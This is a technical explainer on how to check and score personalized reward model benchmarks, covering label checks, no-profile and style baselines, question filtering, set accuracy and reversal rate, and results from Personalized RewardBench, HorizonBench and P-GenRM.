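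How realistic a test needs to be depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. If a model fails when the profile plainly states one of two opposed preferences, it is unlikely to do better with subtler ones, and the experimenter has learned this with little effort and with certain labels. Success on the same set is weaker evidence because the set contains only the clearest conflicts. To test subtler preferences, the experimenter can keep the prompt and soften the preferences step by step. For the bread question, user 1 might first reject all theory, then accept one sentence of it, and finally only prefer that the instruction come first. At each step the responses become more alike and the labels less certain. By the last step, the experimenter would need people to confirm that the two users still rank the responses in opposite orders.

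## Checking that only the preference decides the label

A scorer can pick the labelled response for a reason unrelated to the user, as the word counter did with the bread question. Testing both users on the same two responses cancels out differences in general quality, but many benchmarks test only one user per pair, and even a balanced set can have labels that people would dispute. Six checks catch most of these faults before the experimenter scores any model of interest. The checks start with the labels, because the other results mean little if the labels are wrong.

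| Check | How to run it | Expected result with two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | People read the prompt, the user's preference and both responses, without the label, and choose for that user | They choose the labelled response |
| General quality | Other people rate both responses without seeing any preference | Equal ratings |
| No profile | A strong model chooses without any information about the user | Right half the time |
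| Style | A simple classifier chooses from features such as length and punctuation | Right half the time |
| Paraphrase | A model rewords both responses, and the scorers choose again | Almost no change in accuracy |
| True preference | A strong model chooses after reading the preference itself | Right nearly every time |

In a balanced set, the no-profile and style checks always give 50% accuracy, so the experimenter should instead check that the two responses get similar scores.

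### How Personalized RewardBench made its pairs

*Personalized RewardBench* is a useful example because it reports detailed results for some version of all six checks. Its questions come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), which collected real people's posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a title, which serves as the prompt, and a description of what the person needs. A language model turned each description into a rubric, a list of about five points that a good answer should address. Annotators compared 100 of these rubrics with the descriptions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. The user profile consists of the same person's earlier posts, and the model under test doesn't see the description of the current question.

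*Personalized RewardBench* uses 2,830 of these questions, each from a different user. A language model wrote two responses to each question, of at most 100 words each. The prompt for the chosen response contained the question, ten related earlier posts and the rubric, and told the model to take the rubric into account. The prompt for the rejected response contained the same material but presented the rubric as a list of things the user did not expect, and told the model to avoid them.

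One user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor and a comparison of the proposed methods. The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and moving towards the discipline that interests the user more. The rejected response recommends changing the focus of the research but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor. Both count as good advice in the benchmark. But almost anyone asking that question would want it answered, so the chosen response is probably better for nearly every user, whatever their history.

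### Labels and general quality

Five annotators divided up the 5,660 responses and rated each one from 1 to 5 on four scales. When an annotator criticized a response, a model rewrote it using the criticism, and a final checker reviewed the result. The first round of repairs covered 156 pairs, and the second 26. The table shows the average ratings, with the chosen response before the slash and the rejected one after it.

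| Category | Pairs | Fit to the rubric | Factual accuracy | Relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 767 | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 989 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 |
| Society and culture | 1,074 | 4.93 / 1.49 | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 |

The annotators found that the chosen response fitted the rubric better in 2,827 pairs and equally well in the other three. An LLM judge given the rubric agreed with the annotators on 97.5 percent of pairs and reached the opposite verdict on nine.

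Much of this near-perfect agreement only confirms that the writing model followed its instructions to cover the rubric in one response and avoid it in the other. Salemi and Zamani used the same judge model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on 100 pairs in which both responses came from systems meant to satisfy the user. The judge scored each response against the rubric, and its preferred response matched the annotators' choice in 73 percent of cases. Agreement was higher in *Personalized RewardBench* because its paired responses differ more, so labels for subtler pairs may be less reliable.

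The chosen responses score higher on general quality than the rejected ones, although the benchmark's makers conclude that both are of similarly high quality and differ only in how well they suit the user. On the three general five-point scales, the chosen responses average between 4.89 and 4.99, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.72. All nine comparisons in the table favour the chosen response. A reward model only has to rank the two responses, so even a half-point difference can decide many rankings if it usually favours the chosen one.

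In the society category, rejected responses average 0.70 points below the maximum for helpfulness, while chosen ones are almost at the maximum. A scorer could ignore the user, always pick the more helpful response and guess when the two are equal. If every shortfall is one point, about 70 percent of the rejected responses have one, and this scorer would be right about 85 percent of the time. If every shortfall is two points, only 35 percent have one, and it would be right about 68 percent of the time.

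The rating procedure may explain part of the gap. Each annotator rated answers on all four scales and needed the rubric for one of them, so they may have rated an answer as less helpful because it left out the rubric's points. The quality ratings should therefore come from people who don't know the preference.

### What models get right without the profile

*Personalized RewardBench* reports its main results for models that did not receive the profile. The profile was withheld to treat all models equally, and because reward models normally train on prompts and responses alone. The main results therefore also serve as the no-profile check. The table shows a selection of them, followed by results for the style classifiers and the model that was given the true rubric. All figures are percentages of pairs, except possibly those for the classifiers, which may have judged responses one at a time.

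| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7 billion parameters | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 1.8 billion parameters | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Classifier using function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Classifier using length, punctuation and similar measures | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
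| Gemini 3 Flash with the true rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

The best score on the benchmark, 75.94 percent, is surprisingly high, because the models had no information about the person. If only the preference decided the label, they would be right about half the time, as models were on Pitis and colleagues' criteria data. The benchmark's paper instead presents the score as evidence that even leading models struggle with personal preferences.

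A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a scorer correctly settles a share $s$ of the pairs on general grounds and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75.94 percent corresponds to $s \approx 0.52$. On this estimate, a model can label about half of the lifestyle pairs without knowing anything about the user, and the preference matters only for the other half.

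The makers attribute the high scores to overlap between personal rubrics and general good sense. Many users want what most people would want, such as clear structure and practical advice. Their example is the PhD question, where talking to one's supervisor is both ordinary professional conduct and something this user asked about.

This explanation is plausible and also accounts for the gap in quality. If a rubric includes something any sensible answer would cover, a response written to avoid it will be worse for everyone, and annotators will rate it as less relevant or less helpful. But the explanation conflicts with the makers' claim that the two responses differ only in personal fit.

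The ratings can't account for the whole pattern of scores. If quality alone decided the scores, accuracy should be highest in the society category, where the gap in helpfulness is largest, and lowest in the lifestyle category, where it is smallest. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on lifestyle than on society, and the six dedicated reward models averaged about 68 percent on both. Three categories are too few to settle the question. A better test would keep only the pairs with equal quality ratings and score them again without the profile. If accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, general quality would explain the result. If it stayed near 70 percent, the models would probably be predicting what people who ask such questions usually want.

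This check needs a strong model. The smallest InternLM2 model scored 48.5 percent on the arts pairs, so testing only that model would have suggested that the pairs were sound. A judge that reads both responses together can also hide the problem if their order affects its choice too much. When Salemi and Zamani asked Qwen 2.5 to choose the better of two responses and then reversed the order, it changed its choice in 78 percent of cases. If the order is random, such a judge is right on half of those pairs, so its accuracy can't exceed 61 percent even if it is right on all the others ($0.78 \times 0.5 + 0.22$).

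A score well below half is also a warning. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that could not see the user's profile preferred the response written without the profile in 62.5 percent of comparisons. When the evaluator could see the profile, the figure fell to 54.8 percent. If a benchmark labelled the personalized response as correct in every such pair, the evaluator would score at most 37.5 percent without seeing the profile. A model could then raise its score just by favouring text that looks personalized, whether or not it suits the user.

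The experimenter can also change the profile and see whether the label changes. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports this comparison for PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models that includes rankings by 1,500 people. The researchers labelled pairs of responses using two kinds of profile, and 87.2 percent of the pairs got the same label with both. They blame this for the disappointing results of training on the data. However, profiles of similar people should often lead to the same label, so this check is most informative when the profiles describe people who want different things.

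### Style and wording

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether two simple classifiers can tell chosen responses from rejected ones by style. One uses only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other uses the response's length, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, density of punctuation and number of sentences. Both were trained on 80 percent of the users and tested on the rest. Accuracy was between 61 and 65 percent, which the paper cites as evidence that style alone does not reliably predict the label.

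Sixty-five percent is far from perfect but well above half. On the arts pairs, the function-word classifier did about as well as GPT-5.1. Some of the difference in style may follow from the content, since an answer that covers five points may need longer sentences or more commas than one that avoids them. The classifiers had an advantage over ordinary reward models because they trained on responses from the same benchmark. A reward model trained on other data may not use the same cues, but one trained on pairs produced in the same way could easily learn them.

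The experimenter should also have the classifier compare the same pairs as the reward models, because labeling one response at a time is harder than comparing two. If the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, 65 percent accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 71 percent on pairs.

For the paraphrase test, the makers had Qwen 2.5 reword every response while keeping its meaning. This reduced the average word overlap between paired responses from 0.404 to 0.344 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The accuracy of six reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points, so these models were evidently not relying on exact phrases. But the starting scores in this test don't match the main results. The largest InternLM2 model averaged 59.7 percent before paraphrasing, compared with about 66 percent in the main results.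 That difference is about three times the largest change from paraphrasing.

Even with consistent figures, the test could not rule out the influence of general quality, because a reworded answer that still ignores the question about the supervisor is as unhelpful as before. Paraphrasing mainly shows whether the scorers depend on particular words, so it is more useful for the bread question, where one shared word could reveal the label.

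### The ceiling with the true preference

When Gemini 3 Flash received the true rubric along with the profile, it chose the correct response in 97.8 to 99.1 percent of pairs. The labels are therefore consistent with the rubrics, and a capable model can recognize the right response once it knows what the user wants. A score of 80 percent would have been a reason to suspect the labels or responses before attributing other models' errors to the models themselves.

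The high ceiling doesn't prove that the task requires much understanding. By the same measure of overlap, the chosen responses share about 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the rubric as the rejected ones do. The makers cite this as evidence that the pairs differ in how well they follow the rubric, but it also means a program that counted shared words might do well once it had the rubric. Running such a program on the same pairs would show how much of the strong model's 98 percent requires more than matching words.

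The makers also attribute the gap of more than 20 points between the profile-free scores and the ceiling to personal preferences. But a model can close that gap only by inferring the rubric from the user's earlier posts, and those posts don't always show what the user will want in an answer to a new question, so even a model that understood the profile perfectly might fall well short of 98 percent. To find a more realistic ceiling, the experimenter could ask people to choose between the responses after reading only the question and the profile.

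### Adding the profile to one-sided pairs

In *Personalized RewardBench*, annotators never found that the rejected response in a pair fitted the user's rubric better. Each rejected response was created only to avoid what one person wanted, so it may not be the best answer for anyone.

Adding a second user would require changing the prompt as well as the profile. For the PhD question, the experimenter might invent a student who has already spoken to the supervisor and now wants to know how to make the research interesting again. The rejected response would suit that student well. But that student wouldn't ask whether to tell the supervisor, so the experimenter would have to shorten the prompt to "Bored with PhD". Both responses would then answer the prompt, and each would have a user who prefers it.

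*Personalized RewardBench* tested whether the user's profile helps. Adding the user's earlier posts directly to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. The researchers suggest that the models had never trained on such input and could not infer what old posts implied about a new question. They then trained a separate model, called a planner, to predict the rubric from the question and the earlier posts, and gave its prediction to the reward models. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above what it had been without the profile.

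The planner may be inferring the user's preferences from the question rather than the profile. It reads both, and its training data contains thousands of rubrics from other users, so it could have learned what people who ask about supervisors tend to want. On one-sided pairs, that is often enough. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a planner that receives only the question, which would test this explanation.

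Salemi and Zamani made a similar comparison for generators. As they increased the number of the user's earlier posts given to the planner from zero to ten, the responses covered more of the rubric, so at least part of the benefit came from the user's history. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the raw posts helped little until the planner, another model, had interpreted them. The average score for covering the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.468 without a profile, 0.471 with the raw posts and 0.534 with the planner.

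Training reward models to use a profile gave mixed results. *Personalized RewardBench* trained five types of personalized reward model on a different dataset, with and without a summary of the user's history. The summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 7.4 points, but in only 5 of 15 for those built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The highest score in either group, 71.2 percent, came from a 3B model in the condition labelled as having no profile, although that model still received some information about the user and lacked only the summary.

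### Filtering out the questions that models can guess

When a benchmark fails the no-profile check, an obvious remedy is to discard the pairs or questions that models can answer without the profile. *HorizonBench* did this before releasing its five-option questions about users whose preferences may have changed. It gave the candidate questions to five models without the full conversation history and kept only those that all five answered incorrectly. The models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

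Of 45,006 candidates, 4,245 (9.4 percent) passed. If the five models had guessed at random and independently, all of them would have been wrong on about 33 percent of questions ($0.8^5$). If they had tended to guess alike, the share would have been higher. The low pass rate therefore means that the models often found the right reply without the full history. Without a filter, many questions would have rewarded models for guessing.

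However, some of those correct answers may have had a legitimate basis. The instructions to the five models mention a subset of the user's conversations, including some before the current one, so "without the full history" still means with some history. If a recent conversation in that subset revealed the current preference, the filter could have discarded a fair question because a model used that conversation to answer correctly.

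The filter also leaves only users whose preferences differ from the models' default. Suppose all five models, without any user history, would answer the restaurant owner's request for a confidence jolt with quick tips. The filter discards the question if she likes quick tips and keeps it if she wants a plan, a story, questions or sympathy.

This makes the usual chance level of 20 percent unreliable. A model that ignores the history and always defaults to quick tips now scores zero. A model that ignores the history but picks at random among the other four preferences scores 25 percent if those four are equally common. A low score on the filtered questions can therefore mean that the model fails to use the history, that its defaults resemble those of the five filter models, or both.

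GPT-5, for example, scored 15.4 percent even on preferences that never changed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also tried a looser filter that kept a question if at least three of the five models got it wrong. Average accuracy on this set was about 12 points higher, at 38.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 53 to 74 percent. The strict filter's scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would misjudge a real user.

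*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a study of older models, suggests further problems with this type of filter. The study used each of 18 models in turn to identify and remove the easy examples from four language-understanding datasets. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none exceeded 45 percent after filtering with one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter model, and models built on the same base as the filter model did especially badly. Human annotators also disagreed on a larger share of the remaining examples.

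Phang and colleagues also found that some of the weakest models scored below chance on the filtered examples. They suggest that these models relied on rules of thumb, and that the filter had kept the examples that contradict those rules. A model that favors quick tips by default could score below chance on a filtered personalization test for the same reason.

*HorizonBench* shows hints of this. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the filter models, scored 23.0 percent, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 32.5 percent. But Claude Opus 4.5 came first even though its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was a filter model. Differences in ability may explain either result, so neither shows how much the filter affected the ranking.

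Comparisons within a model are safer to rely on than its overall score. For example, average accuracy was lower on changed preferences with both the strict and the looser filter. Li, Paranjape and colleagues still found this after they excluded the four of their 25 tested models that had also been used for filtering.

An experimenter who can include a history for each of the five preferences doesn't need to filter this way, because the test then keeps the user who likes quick tips along with the four who don't.

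## Scoring a reward model

Once the labels have passed these checks, the experimenter can score the models. Some reward models return a number for one response at a time, while many LLM judges compare two responses and choose one. In both cases the experimenter needs to know which response the scorer ranks higher for each user, and by how much.

### Collecting the scores

The experimenter scores every response under every preference, changing only the information about the user. With $K$ responses and $K$ preferences, each prompt needs $K^2$ scores, or four for the bread question.

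If the model receives a feedback history, that history must not include the comparisons it has to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) divides each user's comparisons into a reference set, from which the model infers the preference, and a target set that it scores. A random division isn't always enough, because people often compare several responses to the same message. If the history includes a choice of response A over response B, a model can predict the choice of A over C just by recognising A. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits its data by conversation turn, which keeps all the pairs from one message together.

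A judge that compares two responses may favour the one shown first or the one labelled "A". *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) therefore gives the judge each comparison four times, once for every combination of display order and label assignment. Averaging the four answers gives a tie for a judge that always picks the first response, which is fair because that judge ignored the content.

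Choosing a random order for each call requires only one call per user, but it can make a judge seem to use the profiles when it doesn't. Suppose the judge always picks the first response, and the order differs between the two bread users. The judge then picks a different response for each user without using either profile. Over many prompts, it would be right for both users a quarter of the time. If the experimenter makes only one call per user, the judge should see the responses in the same order for both users, and that order should vary between prompts. A judge that always picks the first response is then right for exactly one user on every prompt.

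The experimenter should also decide how to count ties before seeing the results. Half credit works for pairwise accuracy, because it keeps a preference-blind scorer at 50 percent. For set accuracy, a tie should count as a failure. If ties were broken at random instead, a model that gave every response the same score would be right for both users on 25 percent of prompts. The rule matters most for judges that rate responses in whole numbers, as GPT-4 Turbo did for Pitis and colleagues, because such ratings often tie.

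An LLM judge may also give different answers to the same input. Scoring some prompts twice for the same user shows how often the ranking changes by chance. Changes in ranking between users mean little unless they happen more often than that.

### Four measures and their chance levels

Pairwise accuracy is the most common measure. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) defines it for each user as the fraction of that user's comparisons in which the model predicts the user's choice. A preference-blind scorer can get well above 50 percent on this measure, as models did on *Personalized RewardBench* without any profile. On a counterfactual response set, it gets exactly 50 percent because the labels are balanced.

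Each case pairs a prompt with one of its preferences. Best-of-K accuracy is the share of cases in which the response labelled as best gets the highest score of the $K$ responses. With two responses, it equals pairwise accuracy. Set accuracy requires the scorer to pick the best response under every preference tested on a prompt.

The reversal rate is the share of response pairs that the scorer ranks in opposite orders under the two preferences the responses were written for. It doesn't depend on which order is correct, so the experimenter can compute it even when people dispute the labels. A high rate shows that the scorer reacts to the user, but it may react in the wrong direction.

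The table gives the chance levels for a preference-blind scorer without ties and for a coin-flipping scorer, which ranks the responses randomly and independently for each user.

| Measure | Blind, two responses | Coin-flipping, two responses | Blind, $K$ responses | Coin-flipping, $K$ responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best-of-K accuracy | 50% | 50% | $1/K$ | $1/K$ |
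| Set accuracy | 0% | 25% | 0% | $1/K^K$ |
| Reversal rate | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Pairwise accuracy can't distinguish a scorer that ignores the user from one that guesses, but set accuracy and the reversal rate can. With two responses, a set accuracy of 20 percent is higher than a scorer that ignores the user would get, but lower than random guessing would. It usually means that the scorer has a strong default ranking and occasionally, correctly departs from it for a user with different preferences.

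Set accuracy also falls quickly as the set grows. Suppose a scorer gets each matched comparison right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. With two responses, its set accuracy is 64 percent. With three, each user requires two correct comparisons, so best-of-K accuracy is 64 percent and set accuracy is 26 percent. With five, they are 41 percent and about 1 percent. Real errors are not independent, but set accuracies still can't be compared between benchmarks with different numbers of responses.

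### General taste and tracking

Suppose a reward model scores a brief response, A, and a detailed one, B, for two users:

| What the user wants | Score of A (brief) | Score of B (detailed) | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Detail | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The model scores B higher for both users, so it is wrong for the user who wants brevity. Its pairwise accuracy on this prompt is 50 percent, and its set accuracy and reversal rate are zero. A model that ignores the user would get the same results. But B's lead is smaller for the user who wants brevity, as it should be.

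The mean of the two leads measures the model's general taste, and half their difference measures its tracking of the user:

$$g = \frac{0.6 + 1.3}{2} = 0.95, \qquad h = \frac{1.3 - 0.6}{2} = 0.35$$

The model is right for both users only if $h > |g|$, so here tracking ($h$) would have to exceed 0.95 or general taste ($g$) would have to fall below 0.35.

If these scores are on the scale of the standard model of choice, the function $\sigma$ converts the leads into probabilities. The model estimates a 65 percent chance that the user who wants brevity will choose the detailed response, and a 79 percent chance that the other user will. It has learned something about the users' different preferences but still predicts that both will probably choose detail.

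How to repair the model depends on this diagnosis. If $h$ is close to zero, the model needs to make better use of the profile. If $h$ is positive but smaller than $|g|$, a developer could reduce the general taste instead. Subtracting 0.95 from B's lead for both users leaves −0.35 and +0.35, which gives the right ranking each time. A deployed model usually scores responses for one user at a time, so the developer can't average over opposed users and would have to estimate the general taste another way, perhaps by scoring the responses without a profile. Removing all of the general taste would also be a mistake when B leads because A contains a factual error.

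Leads are safer to compare than raw scores because the training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that adding a constant to all of a user's scores on one prompt leaves the predicted choices and the loss unchanged. In the example, A scores higher for the user who wants brevity (0.8) than for the user who wants detail (0.3). Adding 10 to both scores for the user who wants detail would raise her score for A to 10.3 and reverse that order, but the leads, and therefore $g$ and $h$, would stay the same.

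*PerSPL* illustrates the problem with two prompts from one user. A model gives the preferred and rejected responses scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on the other. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100 percent. But if a developer compares each preferred response with each rejected one across both prompts, one comparison in four is wrong, because the preferred response that scored 1 ranks below the rejected response that scored 100. Anyone who wants a single cut-off for "good enough for this user" therefore needs a test besides pairwise accuracy.

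A model whose scores run into the hundreds will usually have a larger $h$ than one whose scores stay between 0 and 2, even if it tracks users no better. The ratio $h/|g|$, which is about 0.37 in the example, avoids this problem. The experimenter can also report the share of prompts on which $h$ is positive, meaning that the model's scores shifted in the right direction. A scorer that guesses at random would get about 50 percent.

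#### Building the split into the model

Eldagla and colleagues build a similar split into the reward model itself. Their method writes user $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a vector from an existing reward model that represents the prompt and response. All users share the matrix $V$, which holds a few directions for scoring responses, and the weights $\bar w$. The term $\delta_u$ is the difference between user $u$'s weights and $\bar w$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero makes the model preference-blind, so the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

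The first test of the method used 60 synthetic users who judged the same responses. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37 percent of the response pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for each user's own direction. The method can therefore find opposed preferences when they exist in this form.

On real data, the personal part did not measurably improve accuracy. The test used 200 users from Community Alignment, a large dataset of people's choices between responses, with a median of 225 pairs per user. The full model was about three points more accurate than the existing reward model, which was right on 64 percent of pairs. But setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the improvement came from a better estimate of what these users like in general. Reporting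 only the three-point gain would have made this look like successful personalization.

The users may still have had individual tastes. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the data from PRISM, which contains rankings by 1,500 people, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so the method would have detected a strong preference of that kind. But it could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the existing reward model doesn't represent in a simple way.

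The same experiments include LoRe, an earlier personalized model that also gives each user weights on shared directions but doesn't allow negative weights. With only one direction, LoRe can't reverse a ranking, so every user gets the same one, and it scored 51 percent on the synthetic data. Allowing negative weights on that direction raised accuracy to 89 percent, because users could then have opposite preferences. LoRe reached the same accuracy with two directions, since one can point the opposite way from the other.

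### From single prompts to a benchmark score

Suppose an experimenter tests a reward model on 100 prompts, each with two responses and two opposed users, and there are no ties. The model is right for both users on 40 prompts, for one user on 50 and for neither on 10. It gets 130 of the 200 comparisons right ($2 \times 40 + 50$), so its pairwise accuracy is 65 percent. Its set accuracy is 40 percent. If $b$ is the share of prompts on which the model is right for both users and $n$ the share on which it is right for neither, then

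$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b - n}{2}$$

Very different models can therefore have the same pairwise accuracy. The table compares this model with two others that also score 65 percent. The last column gives the standard error of pairwise accuracy in percentage points, treating each prompt as one unit.

| Model | Right for both | Right for one | Right for neither | Set accuracy | Reversal rate | Standard error |
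|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 3.2 |
| Strong general taste | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Misread preferences | 65 | 0 | 35 | 65% | 100% | 4.8 |

The model with strong general taste always shifts its scores in the right direction between users, but on 70 prompts the shift is too small to change the ranking. The model that misreads preferences has the highest set accuracy of the three because it changes its ranking between users on every prompt. However, on 35 prompts, over a third of the total, it changes the ranking in the wrong direction and gives both users the wrong response. A developer could reasonably prefer a model that sometimes falls back on general taste, so a results table should report more than set accuracy.

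The standard errors differ because the two comparisons on a prompt are not independent. Treating all 200 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of about 3.4 points for every model in the table, which is too large for the model with strong general taste and too small for the one that misreads preferences. The problem is clearest for a preference-blind model, which gets exactly one comparison right on every prompt and so would score 50 percent on any other sample of prompts too.

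Resampling the prompts gives a correct interval without a formula. The experimenter draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the comparisons that belong to each, and computes the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval, which here runs from roughly 59 to 71 percent for pairwise accuracy and from 30 to 50 percent for set accuracy. To compare two reward models, the experimenter scores both on the same resampled prompts and records the difference each time. If each user contributes many prompts, the experimenter should resample whole users, because a model that gets a user's preferences wrong on one prompt may get them wrong on others.

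Averages can also hide users whom the model serves badly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports accuracy for each user as well as the average, to see whether personalization helps people with minority preferences or only those who resemble the majority. It also uses RewardBench, a general test of reward models, to check whether personalization has made the model worse at judging chat quality, reasoning or safety, which counterfactual accuracy would not show.

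### Reading a user's earlier choices

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, a poster at a July 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how well language models infer a user's preference from a feedback history. Jin, Li and colleagues put the history in the prompt and used synthetic preferences and counterfactual response sets to check whether different histories steered the model towards different responses.

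Off-the-shelf models struggled, both as personalized reward models and as generators. Jin, Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was "almost necessary" for models to use the feedback, and that small fine-tuned models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, improved on off-the-shelf ones. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues swapped the labels in a history, most predictions stayed the same. The conclusion about fine-tuning applies to models available by mid-2025, but the problem has not disappeared. On *HorizonBench*, GPT-6 Astra still did far better when a sentence stated the new preference than when the model had to infer it.

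A history of choices gives limited information about how strong a preference is. Suppose one person chooses the short answer 99 times in 100. In the standard model of choice, a person whose preference is twice as strong would choose it about 9,999 times in 10,000, so the two histories would be nearly identical. Strength matters when a preference competes with something else, such as the scorer's general tendency to score detailed answers higher. If the scorer underestimates the preference's strength, its scores differ too little between users to change the ranking.

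Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study this problem mathematically using a one-layer transformer, a very simple version of the network behind language models. It averages a person's choices and converts the average into a prediction with a fixed linear rule. As preferences get stronger, the average changes less and less, so no single linear rule can recover every person's preferences. The predicted probabilities remain wrong for some people even with unlimited choices. To address this, they add the time each person took to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

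The proof depends on the simple network, so it doesn't establish the fundamental limit of learning from binary choices that they describe. Given enough varied choices, ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's weights under the same assumptions. Accuracy also depends only on the ranking, which can be right even when the probability is wrong. The theorem therefore can't explain why large language models struggled in the study by Jin, Li and colleagues. But any method would have difficulty estimating how strong a preference is from only three or four choices.

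#### What inferred personas and stated criteria add

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning about the user before it scores a pair of responses. It reads the new prompt and three of the user's earlier choices, describes the user's likely preferences for that situation, turns them into weighted criteria, and scores both responses against them. The model first learns from analyses that OpenAI's o3 wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for ranking the responses correctly and for covering the criteria the user stated. At test time, the model doesn't need stated criteria and can infer them from the user's earlier choices.

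Before training the model, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each kind of user information helped o3 as a judge. They used 15 percent of PRISM, whose participants had described themselves and said what they wanted from an AI system. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Information given to the judge | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | |
| Self-description | 63.2% | 0.8 |
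| Demographic details | 63.3% | 0.9 |
| Ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity matter | 63.6% | 1.2 |
| Persona that the judge infers itself | 64.0% | 1.6 |
| Stated requirements for the style of response | 64.2% | 1.8 |
| Persona, stated requirements and ratings together | 66.2% | 3.8 |

The inferred persona helped about as much as the stated requirements, and combining both with the ratings helped more than any one alone. But all the gains are small compared with the 62.4 percent accuracy the judge reached without any information about the user. The results have no error estimates. If the sample contained 1,000 independent comparisons, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Differences between conditions would vary somewhat less, since the judge saw the same pairs each time.

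Some of the stated requirements may also not be specific to the user. One example asks the AI to be kind and respectful and to produce only truthful content, which most people would want. Adding it to the prompt could improve the judge's accuracy by making it weigh general quality more. The experimenter could test this by giving the judge another user's requirements and checking whether accuracy falls.

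The same caution applies to the trained model's results. The main test was PersonalRewardBench, a different benchmark from *Personalized RewardBench*. It contains real choices by users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare anonymous models), filtered to favour users whose choices seem personal. The pairs are one-sided. The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with o3 for comparison.

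| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, with feedback history | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Poddar and colleagues' method, which infers preferences from choices | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| o3 with P-GenRM's instructions | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |

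P-GenRM scored 16 points higher on Chatbot Arena and 13 points higher on PRISM than the untrained Llama judge that had no user information. An ordinary reward model that learned only these users' general taste achieved most of that improvement. P-GenRM beat this ordinary model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, and part of that advantage may come from P-GenRM's written reasoning rather than its knowledge of the user. The ordinary model also beat Poddar and colleagues' personalized method by at least five points on both datasets.

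Fine-tuning can therefore raise accuracy on one-sided pairs by teaching a model what a population likes. Learning general taste can't raise accuracy on a counterfactual response set with balanced labels, so the improvement that Jin, Li and colleagues report is more informative about personalization, even though the preferences they used were synthetic.

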